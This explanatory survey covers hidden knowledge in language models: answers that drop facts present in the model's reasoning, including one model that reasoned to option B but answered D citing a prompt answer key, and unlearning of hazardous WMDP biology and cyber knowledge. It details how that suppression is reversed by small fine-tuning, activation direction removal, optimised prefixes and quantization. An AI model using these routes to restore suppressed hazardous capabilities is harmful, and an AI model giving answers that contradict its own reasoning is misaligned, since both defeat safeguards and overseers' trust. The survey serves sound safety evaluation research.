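The researchers also gave R1's thinking to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and had it write the answer instead. On topics about specific events, V3's answers included "transparency" in 52 cases where R1's did not, and the word for "fact" or "evidence" in 58 such cases.

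If a fact appears in a model's thinking but not in its answer, and neither the prompt nor a search supplied it, then the model recalled it from its weights and something at the answering stage removed it. A tester who scored only the answer would wrongly record that the model lacked the fact, and reading the thinking would correct the mistake.

In the audit's 72 cases, DeepSeek's R1 gave answers that dropped the subject, but this doesn't quite establish that R1 knew 72 facts and withheld them. The keywords came from the prompt, so R1 could repeat them in its thinking without knowing anything about the topic. Qiu and colleagues also counted words without checking whether the thinking was true. Some of the suppression may have come from outside the weights, because the researchers used DeepSeek's online service and could not tell whether it filtered text between the thinking and the answer.

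*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a cleaner example from outside politics, using multiple-choice questions with known answers and misleading hints. On one medical question, Step-3.5-Flash identified option B as correct in its thinking but answered D, which it attributed to an answer key in the prompt.

### How newer models differ

Not every Chinese model suppresses such facts. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answers "Yes" and describes the documentation. By contrast, DeepSeek V4 Flash in *InfoOps Bench* (2026) complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. That gap measures willingness to write such claims, not knowledge.

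The company Interpretic AI has since used Pan and Xu's questions to test Qwen3.8-27B, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a Chinese-language news article. It had another model judge the answers to 113 sensitive questions in Chinese. The judge labelled 98 answers censored before the company edited Qwen's weights, and 4 after. Interpretic AI does not present either figure as a measure of accuracy, and warns that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

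## Hazardous knowledge that unlearning hid but did not remove

Unlearning experiments include a score from before the suppression, which is missing for the Chinese models. Researchers take a model that answers a set of questions well, edit it until its score falls almost to chance, and then try to restore the score.

Most of these experiments use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has four-option questions on subjects close to hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology (WMDP-Bio) and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so a high score does not show that a model could help anyone do harm. For each subject, WMDP also includes a forget set of text covering what the model should lose and a retain set covering what it should keep, such as general biology.

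### How the methods work

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Training lowers a model's loss on a text, which is the negative log-probability the model gives to it, and gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set. Left unchecked, this soon ruins the whole model, so a variant called gradient difference also trains on the retain set:

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

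The constant α sets how strongly to protect the retained material. The forget term has no floor, because the model can always make the text a little less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces it with a term that levels off. Let r be the probability that the edited model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO then minimises

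(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. At the start r is 1. As r falls towards 0 the term also approaches 0, so the pressure eases once the answer has become improbable. The name comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO uses only the rejected ones.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, works on the model's activations instead of its answers. It trains a few of the early layers on this objective:

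loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the retain set

M(t) stands for the edited model's activations at token t, M₀(t) for the original model's, u for a fixed random vector and c for its size. On hazardous text, the later layers therefore receive noise instead of a usable representation of the question, while on other text they receive roughly what they did before. RMU reacts strongly to keywords, and once one appears, the distortion lasts for the rest of the text and the model writes gibberish.

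These objectives all reward a model for failing to produce the knowledge, whether or not the knowledge is still in the weights. RMU also leaves most layers unchanged.

### From 29.9% back to 62.4%

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested how much knowledge survives unlearning in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. RMU lowered its WMDP-Bio score from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. A second version, made with NPO, scored 29.5% on WMDP-Bio. For comparison, they used safety training to teach a third version to prefer one of 80 stock refusals to the correct answer, and it scored 27.9%.

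All these scores come from forced choice, which can often get past an ordinary refusal but did not expose the knowledge here. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the question before the model compares the options. The safety-trained version was trained on multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was the rejected answer, which probably lowered the probabilities that forced choice compares.

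The researchers then tried several ways to restore the score. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

| Recovery method | Changes weights? | RMU | NPO | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | No | 31.8 (0.06) | 38.6 (0.26) | 48.2 (0.56) |
| Adding an optimised text before the question | No | 53.9 (0.70) | 46.0 (0.47) | 49.0 (0.58) |
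| Removing directions from the activations | No | 64.7 (1.01) | 45.1 (0.45) | 50.7 (0.62) |
| Deleting selected weights | Deletes 1–2% | 54.0 (0.70) | 40.4 (0.31) | 50.4 (0.62) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | Yes | 62.4 (0.94) | 47.4 (0.51) | 57.3 (0.81) |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | Yes | 61.6 (0.92) | 52.7 (0.66) | 57.0 (0.80) |

For RMU and five forget-set examples, the recovery fraction is (62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or about 0.94. The 32.5-point rise means the model answered about 410 more questions correctly, and five short texts cannot contain the facts needed for that many. The ten retain-set examples came from general biology, which the benchmark keeps separate from the hazardous material, so they are even less likely to have taught the answers. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered completely.

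The methods that left the weights alone are even stronger evidence, because any knowledge they recovered had to be in the weights already. Łucki and colleagues found the directions by comparing the average activations of the original and edited models at each layer, then removed the difference while the edited model was running. An average difference cannot contain the answers to individual questions, for the same reason that a refusal direction cannot. Removing it returned the RMU version to 64.7%, slightly above its score before unlearning. RMU pushes all hazardous text towards one vector, which may be why the method worked better on it than on the others.

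An automated search produced the optimised text using only six questions, yet the text raised accuracy across the whole test. Earlier researchers had reported that the standard search failed against RMU. It succeeded once Łucki and colleagues adapted it to the way RMU works, so the earlier failure was due more to the search method than to the model.

A tester who relied only on the logit lens could also have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. This technique reads answers from intermediate layers by converting each layer's activations into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. It reached 66.2% on the original model but only 31.8% on the RMU version, even at the best layer.

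However, the texts that raised the RMU version's score most did not always restore its ability to hold a conversation. Other texts did restore fluent replies, but the replies were often wrong and overconfident.

NPO best resisted attempts to recover the hazardous knowledge, and it showed signs of deeper unlearning. It also did more damage to general ability, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. RMU did the least damage, but after training on a handful of examples, the RMU model recovered more hazardous knowledge than the safety-trained version did. On this evidence, a developer who chose RMU over refusal training gained no extra protection against someone who has the weights.

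### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

General biology still has something in common with hazardous biology, so a sceptic could argue that fine-tuning taught the model a little after all. Deeb and Roger's retraining test removes most of that doubt. It starts from a definition of complete removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

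I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Imagine a second world in which the World Health Organization was founded in 1949 instead of 1948, with a model trained and then unlearned in each world. If unlearning had worked, nobody could tell from the two sets of weights which model came from which world. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Any model with a rough grasp of history can rule out a founding date a million years ago.

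Nobody can compute this quantity directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help to predict one another. Divide them at random into five parts, and call four of them T and the fifth V.
2. Unlearn T and V together.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

The facts in T give no information about those in V, so if retraining on T raises accuracy on V, the answers were still in the weights. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the result did not depend on a single format.

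They used four sets of facts. Two of them, Years and Random Birthdays, are the 20th-century dates and invented birthdays mentioned earlier. No model could have met the birthdays in pretraining, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning. The other two sets come from existing tests:

- For MMLU, they grouped the exam's subjects into ten broad categories with little in common. They used four as T, one as V and the other five as material to retain.
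- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. An aggressive filter removed questions that resembled one another.

Their main model was Llama 3 8B, and they unlearned the facts with RMU, gradient difference, or training on incorrect answers. They allowed each method to lower the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. For the three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, accuracy on the Years facts was still high after retraining.

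The 88% figure is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it overstates how much of the accuracy lost to unlearning was recovered. In an invented example, the original model scores 40% on a four-option test, both before and after retraining. Unlearning lowers the score to 27%, and retraining raises it to 35.2%. The recovery rate is 35.2 / 40, or 88%, but the recovery fraction is (35.2 − 27) / (40 − 27), or 0.63. The distortion shrinks as the original score rises. If the original model scored 90% and retraining raised the unlearned model from 27% to 79.2%, the rate would again be 88%, but the fraction would be 0.83.

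Deeb and Roger also tried several training lengths and learning rates and reported the result with the highest accuracy on V, which makes recovery look slightly better than it was. Neither point overturns their conclusion, because accuracy on V returned close to its original level for the pretrained facts.

For the birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%. Guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25% if the original model scored near 100%, so very little came back with those two methods. The test can recover birthdays, as it did in the model that the researchers had deliberately trained to hide them. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to erase. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more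 durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining. However, the birthdays did come back with an earlier version of the data, which contained a few duplicate names with conflicting birthdays, so the result may be sensitive to small details.

### Recovery from related text and from rounding

An attacker may not have any of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied what they call benign relearning, which is fine-tuning on harmless text that is related to the unlearned knowledge but does not contain the answers.

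Two of their experiments used fiction. In one, they made a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. They then retrained it on some of these, none of which mentioned a particular book, and checked whether it could name that book. When asked to complete a list of one author's famous works, the original model wrote "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model wrote "Tensor Law", and the retrained model wrote "Le Petit Sultan" again. In the other experiment, a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books named the champion of the house-elves as "Emily". After retraining on passages that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger".

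The method worked more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been heavier. More retraining did not always help, since success with the invented authors fell after about 40 steps. These titles and names are almost impossible to guess, and Hu and colleagues checked that they could not be inferred from the retraining text alone.

They also tried WMDP, relearning on general paragraphs that a GPT model wrote from public articles. A judge model rated how relevant the replies were, and in one example the rating fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after relearning. The control is weaker here because the articles were relevant to the questions, so a model that had just read about the subject might give more relevant replies without recalling any lost facts.

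Knowledge can also return without further training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that it can be restored by quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, usually to save memory. Unlearning tends to change weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can cancel a small change. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. Rounding adds no information about biology or any other subject, so whatever returns this way must have been in the weights. Someone could therefore undo the unlearning by accident when compressing the model to fit on a smaller computer.

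### Twelve methods in 2026

Newer methods have had broadly similar results. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou compared 12 methods on four models. They gave almost every unlearned model the same short relearning on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows results in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which before unlearning scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio and 65.7% on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the unlearned subjects. Adaptive-RMU and SimNPO are later variants of RMU and NPO.

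| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after relearning | General MMLU after unlearning | General MMLU after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 65.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 27.2 | 24.0 | 25.7 |

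The methods that looked best before relearning had the largest recoveries after it. Adaptive-RMU had brought the model almost to chance, and relearning raised the score by 41.8 points. This is partly arithmetic, because a method that suppresses more leaves more to recover. The recovery fractions for the first four methods all lie between 0.97 and 1.00, so relearning reversed nearly all of the suppression, however well each method had first hidden the knowledge.

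The relearning documents came from the forget set, so they could have taught the model something new. Three other unlearning methods had left the model almost unchanged, and relearning raised its WMDP-Bio score by less than a point in each case, so the documents added little to what an intact model already knew. This comparison doesn't rule out that they would teach more to a model that lacked the knowledge.

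General scores show that gradient ascent and gradient difference had reduced the model to guessing on every subject, which is why they appear to have resisted relearning. Ataee and Triantafillou found a sign of this damage inside the models. For each weight, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss over a collection of texts, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. They then calculated how far the whole set of values shifted during unlearning. RMU shifted it by 7.05% on hazardous text and 0.24% on Wikipedia text, while gradient ascent shifted it by 4.17% on hazardous text and 15.26% on Wikipedia text. A large shift on ordinary text is a sign that the model is broken, and a broken model's failure to recover is not evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge.

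Relearning can also repair such a model. After gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B, relearning from fifty documents on hazardous subjects raised the average score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity by 16.5 points, but it also raised the general score from 26.3% to 54.5%. Those documents could not have taught the model the rest of MMLU, so relearning must have restored abilities that the damage had blocked generally. A tester who reported only the hazardous score would have mistaken this general repair for the reversal of a targeted edit.

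Unlearning can also lower default scores on harmless subjects. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 82 of MMLU's 100 computer security questions after one of the methods that barely changed it, 58 after RMU and 32 after Adaptive-RMU. An unlearned model can therefore know much more than its default score shows about ordinary subjects related to the hazardous ones.

### Larger models and more durable methods

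Nearly all this evidence comes from small models, so how well unlearning holds up in the largest ones remains unknown. Most of the experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the experiment with invented authors used a smaller one. The largest model in the 2026 comparison was Qwen3-32B, but its results help little with this question. After ten of the 12 methods, it scored between 82.8% and 83.1% on WMDP-Bio, slightly above its original 81.5%, so there was no loss to recover. Yet some of these methods had made it far worse at predicting passages on the same subjects, and Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether the multiple-choice test missed a real effect.

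Several newer methods are designed specifically to resist fine-tuning, which makes it easier to check the complaint that researchers have attacked only early methods. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. After an extensive search over training settings, they fine-tuned the RepNoise model to an accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Łucki and colleagues report that another method, TAR, stops some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others.

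In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suppose that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set, which would explain why retraining on part of the set brings back the rest. Their method tries to create several separate mechanisms. With three groups of facts, A, B and C, it first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Retraining on B should then undo whatever suppresses B but leave in place the mechanism that suppresses only A.

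In a toy problem where a simple classifier had to label points on a plane, retraining on B returned accuracy on A to 93% after standard unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. On Zephyr-7B, layering also made RMU harder to reverse, but mostly in one direction. Retraining on facts from a later group recovered little of the earlier ones, while retraining on facts from the first group recovered more of the rest. Qian and colleagues then found a stronger attack on their own method. When they retrained on running text instead of multiple-choice questions, the layered version's accuracy rose by a further 10% on average in the direction it had protected best, though it kept some of its advantage.

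That advantage is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger had warned that their test could fail if a model hid different facts in different places, and layered unlearning is designed to create separate hiding mechanisms. A model can therefore do better on the retraining test even if all of its knowledge is still in the weights.

Work from November 2026 tries to make relearning slow. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, start from a standard result about gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind fine-tuning. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the distance to the best weights after t steps satisfies

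distance² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × (starting distance)²

The condition number, κ, is the steepest curvature of the bowl divided by the gentlest. After 50 steps, the factor falls to about 0.005 when κ = 10, but only to 0.95 when κ = 1,000. Earlier defences therefore tried to give harmful training data a very large κ. But the formula is only an upper limit, so an attacker may progress much faster than it suggests. Nguyen and colleagues show that the slope matters too, so their method also flattens the loss around the released weights, which leaves harmful fine-tuning little slope to follow. They report that models treated this way resist relearning better after unlearning.

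The theory assumes a bowl shape that real language models do not have, and the knowledge still returns, though more slowly. The slower return also makes the retraining test harder to interpret, because a tester who stops too early will see the same low score whether the knowledge is absent or slow to come back. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, such as one whose developers filtered the hazardous material out of its training data.

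## Comparison with models that never learned the hazardous material

Researchers can measure how much of an unlearned model's recovery comes from new learning by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw the hazardous material. If that model's score rises just as fast, the fine-tuning taught the facts. If the unlearned model's score rises much faster, the unlearned model probably still held some of them.

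In a hypothetical example, an unlearned model and a model that never saw the hazardous material both score 28% on a test. After the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model scores 60% and the other scores 36%. Teaching can explain about 8 points of the unlearned model's 32-point rise, and knowledge left in its weights could explain the other 24. Without the comparison model, the tester might attribute all 32 points to hidden knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some tests of unlearning add so much new information that they may re-teach the model.

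Ideally, the comparison model would differ from the tested model only in never having learned the hazardous material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a model retrained from scratch without that material as the gold standard in classical machine unlearning, but retraining takes too much computation for today's large language models. Retraining is more feasible at a smaller scale.

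### Models that differ only in their training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer exercises. One model received the data unfiltered. The others had the same design and training settings, but a filter first removed documents related to hazardous biology from their data.

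The filter had two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flagged any document that contained at least two of them. Another language model had extracted the terms from the papers in WMDP-Bio's forget set.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and decided which to discard.

The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage, the classifier, and discarded every document the blocklist flagged. This removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those used in the final stage of training. The weak version filtered the web text the same way but used the classifier on the final-stage data, where it removed only 4.96% of documents. Training repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models reached 550 billion tokens. Even running both filter stages on all the data would have added less than 1% to the training computation.

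The table gives the results in percent. Guessing would yield 25% in every column.

| Model | WMDP-Bio: all questions | WMDP-Bio: shortcut questions | WMDP-Bio: robust questions | WMDP-Bio: fill-in | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

Filtering had little effect on general ability. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading, compared with 57.9% for the weakly filtered model and 55.5% for the strongly filtered one.

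The filter might also have removed examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice exercises from other subjects. Both models' scores on the robust questions rose by about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them.

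### Right answers without knowledge

The filtered models scored about 40% on the full test, well above chance, although they had seen little of the material. Much of this score may come from flaws in the questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three larger models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time when O'Brien and colleagues showed them the four options without the question.

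All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, which O'Brien and colleagues classed as shortcut questions. The other 868 form the robust set. The researchers also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions and cloze scoring, so the model never sees the options side by side. It leaves out questions that only make sense with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

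These changes greatly alter the estimate of what a model knows. After the usual correction for guessing, the strongly filtered model's 39.9% on the full test would mean that it knows about 20% of the answers, compared with 13% based on the robust questions and none based on its fill-in score. For the unfiltered model, the three estimates are 37%, 24% and 15%. The fill-in estimates may be too low, since cloze scoring can miss knowledge that a model has, but the full-test estimates are clearly too high.

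Stronger models show the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on all the questions, 64.6% on the robust ones and 46.3% on the fill-in version.

Elicitation can also make a model better at using shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to optimise a disturbance to the models' activations, then applied it to the rest of the test. It was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their fill-in scores. The researchers suspect it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

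O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on papers that another model had rewritten to contain false biology. This often raised their WMDP-Bio scores, although false statements should not teach correct answers. The researchers suggest that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit flaws in the questions.

To show hazardous knowledge, a WMDP-Bio score should therefore exceed both 25% and what a comparable model can achieve without the material, or with the questions hidden. Some of the earlier unlearning results pass this test more easily than others. Łucki and colleagues raised an unlearned model's score to 53.9% by adding optimised text before each question, but larger models did about as well without seeing the questions. Fine-tuning and removing directions from the activations raised it above 60%, which shortcuts alone are less likely to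 explain.

### How fast the score returns

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to give the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the WMDP papers. These papers come from the same body of research as the test questions, so the training could teach the models some of the answers.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same fine-tuning to copies of the unfiltered model in which circuit breaking had suppressed the hazardous knowledge. After pretraining, this method adds small trainable components to several layers and adjusts them until the model's activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. Before fine-tuning, circuit breaking had lowered scores on the robust questions slightly more than filtering had.

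According to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, the circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved but remained noticeably below that level. This difference supports the view that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gave even clearer evidence. Circuit breaking again lost its effect quickly, while the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change. The filtered models therefore learned nothing useful for the test from this text, so the circuit-breaking model is unlikely to have learned the answers from it either.

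Relearning speed can also be evidence of whether a model already stored a particular fact, even when the training supplies every answer. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the catalogue numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and treated a fact as already stored if at least one answer was correct. The model learned these facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the others. Among the stored facts, those answered correctly in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 pass, and the rest took 3.4.

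Common facts are also easier to learn, but prior knowledge remained the strongest predictor of learning when Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi accounted for how often the terms and numbers appear in medical sources. However, these results are averages, and around the fourth pass the model was learning almost a tenth of the apparently unknown facts per pass. Quick learning of a single fact is therefore weak evidence that the model already knew it.

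Slow relearning is harder to interpret. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned on data that lacked some of its rules. The longer they were fine-tuned, the longer they took to relearn the missing rules. For the grammar's lowest level, a randomly initialized network learned the rules faster than a fine-tuned network relearned them, because the fine-tuned network first had to undo its suppression of them. A tester who judged by speed alone would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuned network had never known those rules.

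Differences in background knowledge can cause the opposite error. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flags much ordinary biology along with the hazardous material. In one labelled set, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. An unlearned model has already trained on that ordinary biology, so it may learn new facts about the subject faster than a filtered model, even if unlearning removed the old ones.

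### How the cost of recovery changes with size

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving other knowledge, including biology. They filtered individual tokens because an otherwise harmless document may contain a short medical passage. In the milder version, they let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. In the stricter version, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

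At 1.8 billion parameters, the more strictly filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

To measure how hard the missing ability was to restore, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They did the same with models that had unlearned medicine through RMU. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, and this ratio fell faster with size for the RMU models than for the filtered ones. At the largest size, recovery took 13 times as many tokens after strict token filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after mild token filtering, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

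The small gap for document filtering shows that speed does not always clearly distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. The RMU model started with much worse predictions, so it had to improve more. Familiarity with medical vocabulary and style also improves results on this measure, and a model can gain that familiarity without learning many facts.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported similar experiments with models that predict hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all available proteins and some without viral ones. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins.

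The effect of filtering grew with model size, mainly because models trained on unfiltered data improved faster. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 when the training data excluded viral proteins. For other proteins, the gains were nearly identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

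Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows how many exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each) this took for models trained with the broadest filter. The sequence results are for one large group of viral proteins, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria or have no assigned class.

| Parameters | Predicting hidden parts of viral sequences | Predicting effects of viral mutations |
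|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

Models of every size recovered within 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, less than half a percent of the roughly 315 billion used in pretraining. The most expensive recovery would cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. Since the filter had removed viral proteins and their close relatives, the fine-tuning must have taught the models most of what they gained. A model's score can therefore recover fully and cheaply even when the model had little hidden knowledge.

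In Maiwald and colleagues' models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it fell. One possible reason is that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave models of every size the same amount. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may have affected the trend.

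### Why filtered models are imperfect controls

A filtered model may still have learned some of the hazardous material, because filters miss documents. In labelled tests, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught about 98% of relevant documents. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their filter's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They also cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Larger models may learn more from the few passages that a filter misses.

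*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that relies less on perfect labels. During pretraining, it concentrates the unwanted knowledge in a chosen part of the network, which developers can then remove. In an experiment with two languages, little information from unlabelled examples leaked into the rest of the network.

A model can also use related knowledge to infer some of what a filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, but the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. It is fairer to compare the two models after the same training, because a comparison with the unfiltered model's original score could suggest that the filtered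 model had held much of the missing knowledge all along.

A filtered model can use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP collection. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

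## Wikipedia facts that models can complete but not answer questions about

Even when nobody has tried to suppress a fact, a model may complete a Wikipedia passage containing it correctly but get it wrong when asked a plain question. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to measure how often this happens. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it learned from, and they use recall to mean being able to produce an encoded fact in answer to a question.

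### Ten questions about one fact

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts, each connecting two things named in a Wikipedia article. According to one article, for example, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group, Friends Again. The article names the band first and Paterson later. Each fact has ten questions:

- **Completion:** the model receives the passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears, and continues it.
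- **Question with passage:** the model receives the same passage, but a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished last sentence.
- **Two direct questions:** these ask for the bassist without the passage, once in words close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language.
- **Two reverse questions:** these name Paterson and ask for the band, again in two wordings.
- **Four multiple-choice questions:** these repeat the direct and reverse questions with four options each.

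Calderon and colleagues put every question to 13 models eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models have no built-in thinking, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step instead. A question's grade leaves out partial and unclear responses:

grade = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

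A fact counts as encoded if, with thinking off, the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the passage. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The multiple-choice questions measure whether a model can recognise the answer and are not used in either definition.

### Five profiles

The researchers illustrate the possible outcomes with the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model's results on this fact would fit one of five profiles:

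- **Encoding failure:** the model cannot complete the passage, and it cannot answer all four questions even with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the model completes the passage but misses at least one of the four questions, with or without thinking.
- **Direct recall:** the model completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the model completes the passage but needs thinking to answer all four questions.
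- **Inference without encoding:** the model cannot complete the passage but answers all four questions with thinking. It might work out that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk.

The table shows the results for seven of the models as percentages of all facts. The remainder, at most about 1% for each model, is inference without encoding.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
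|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
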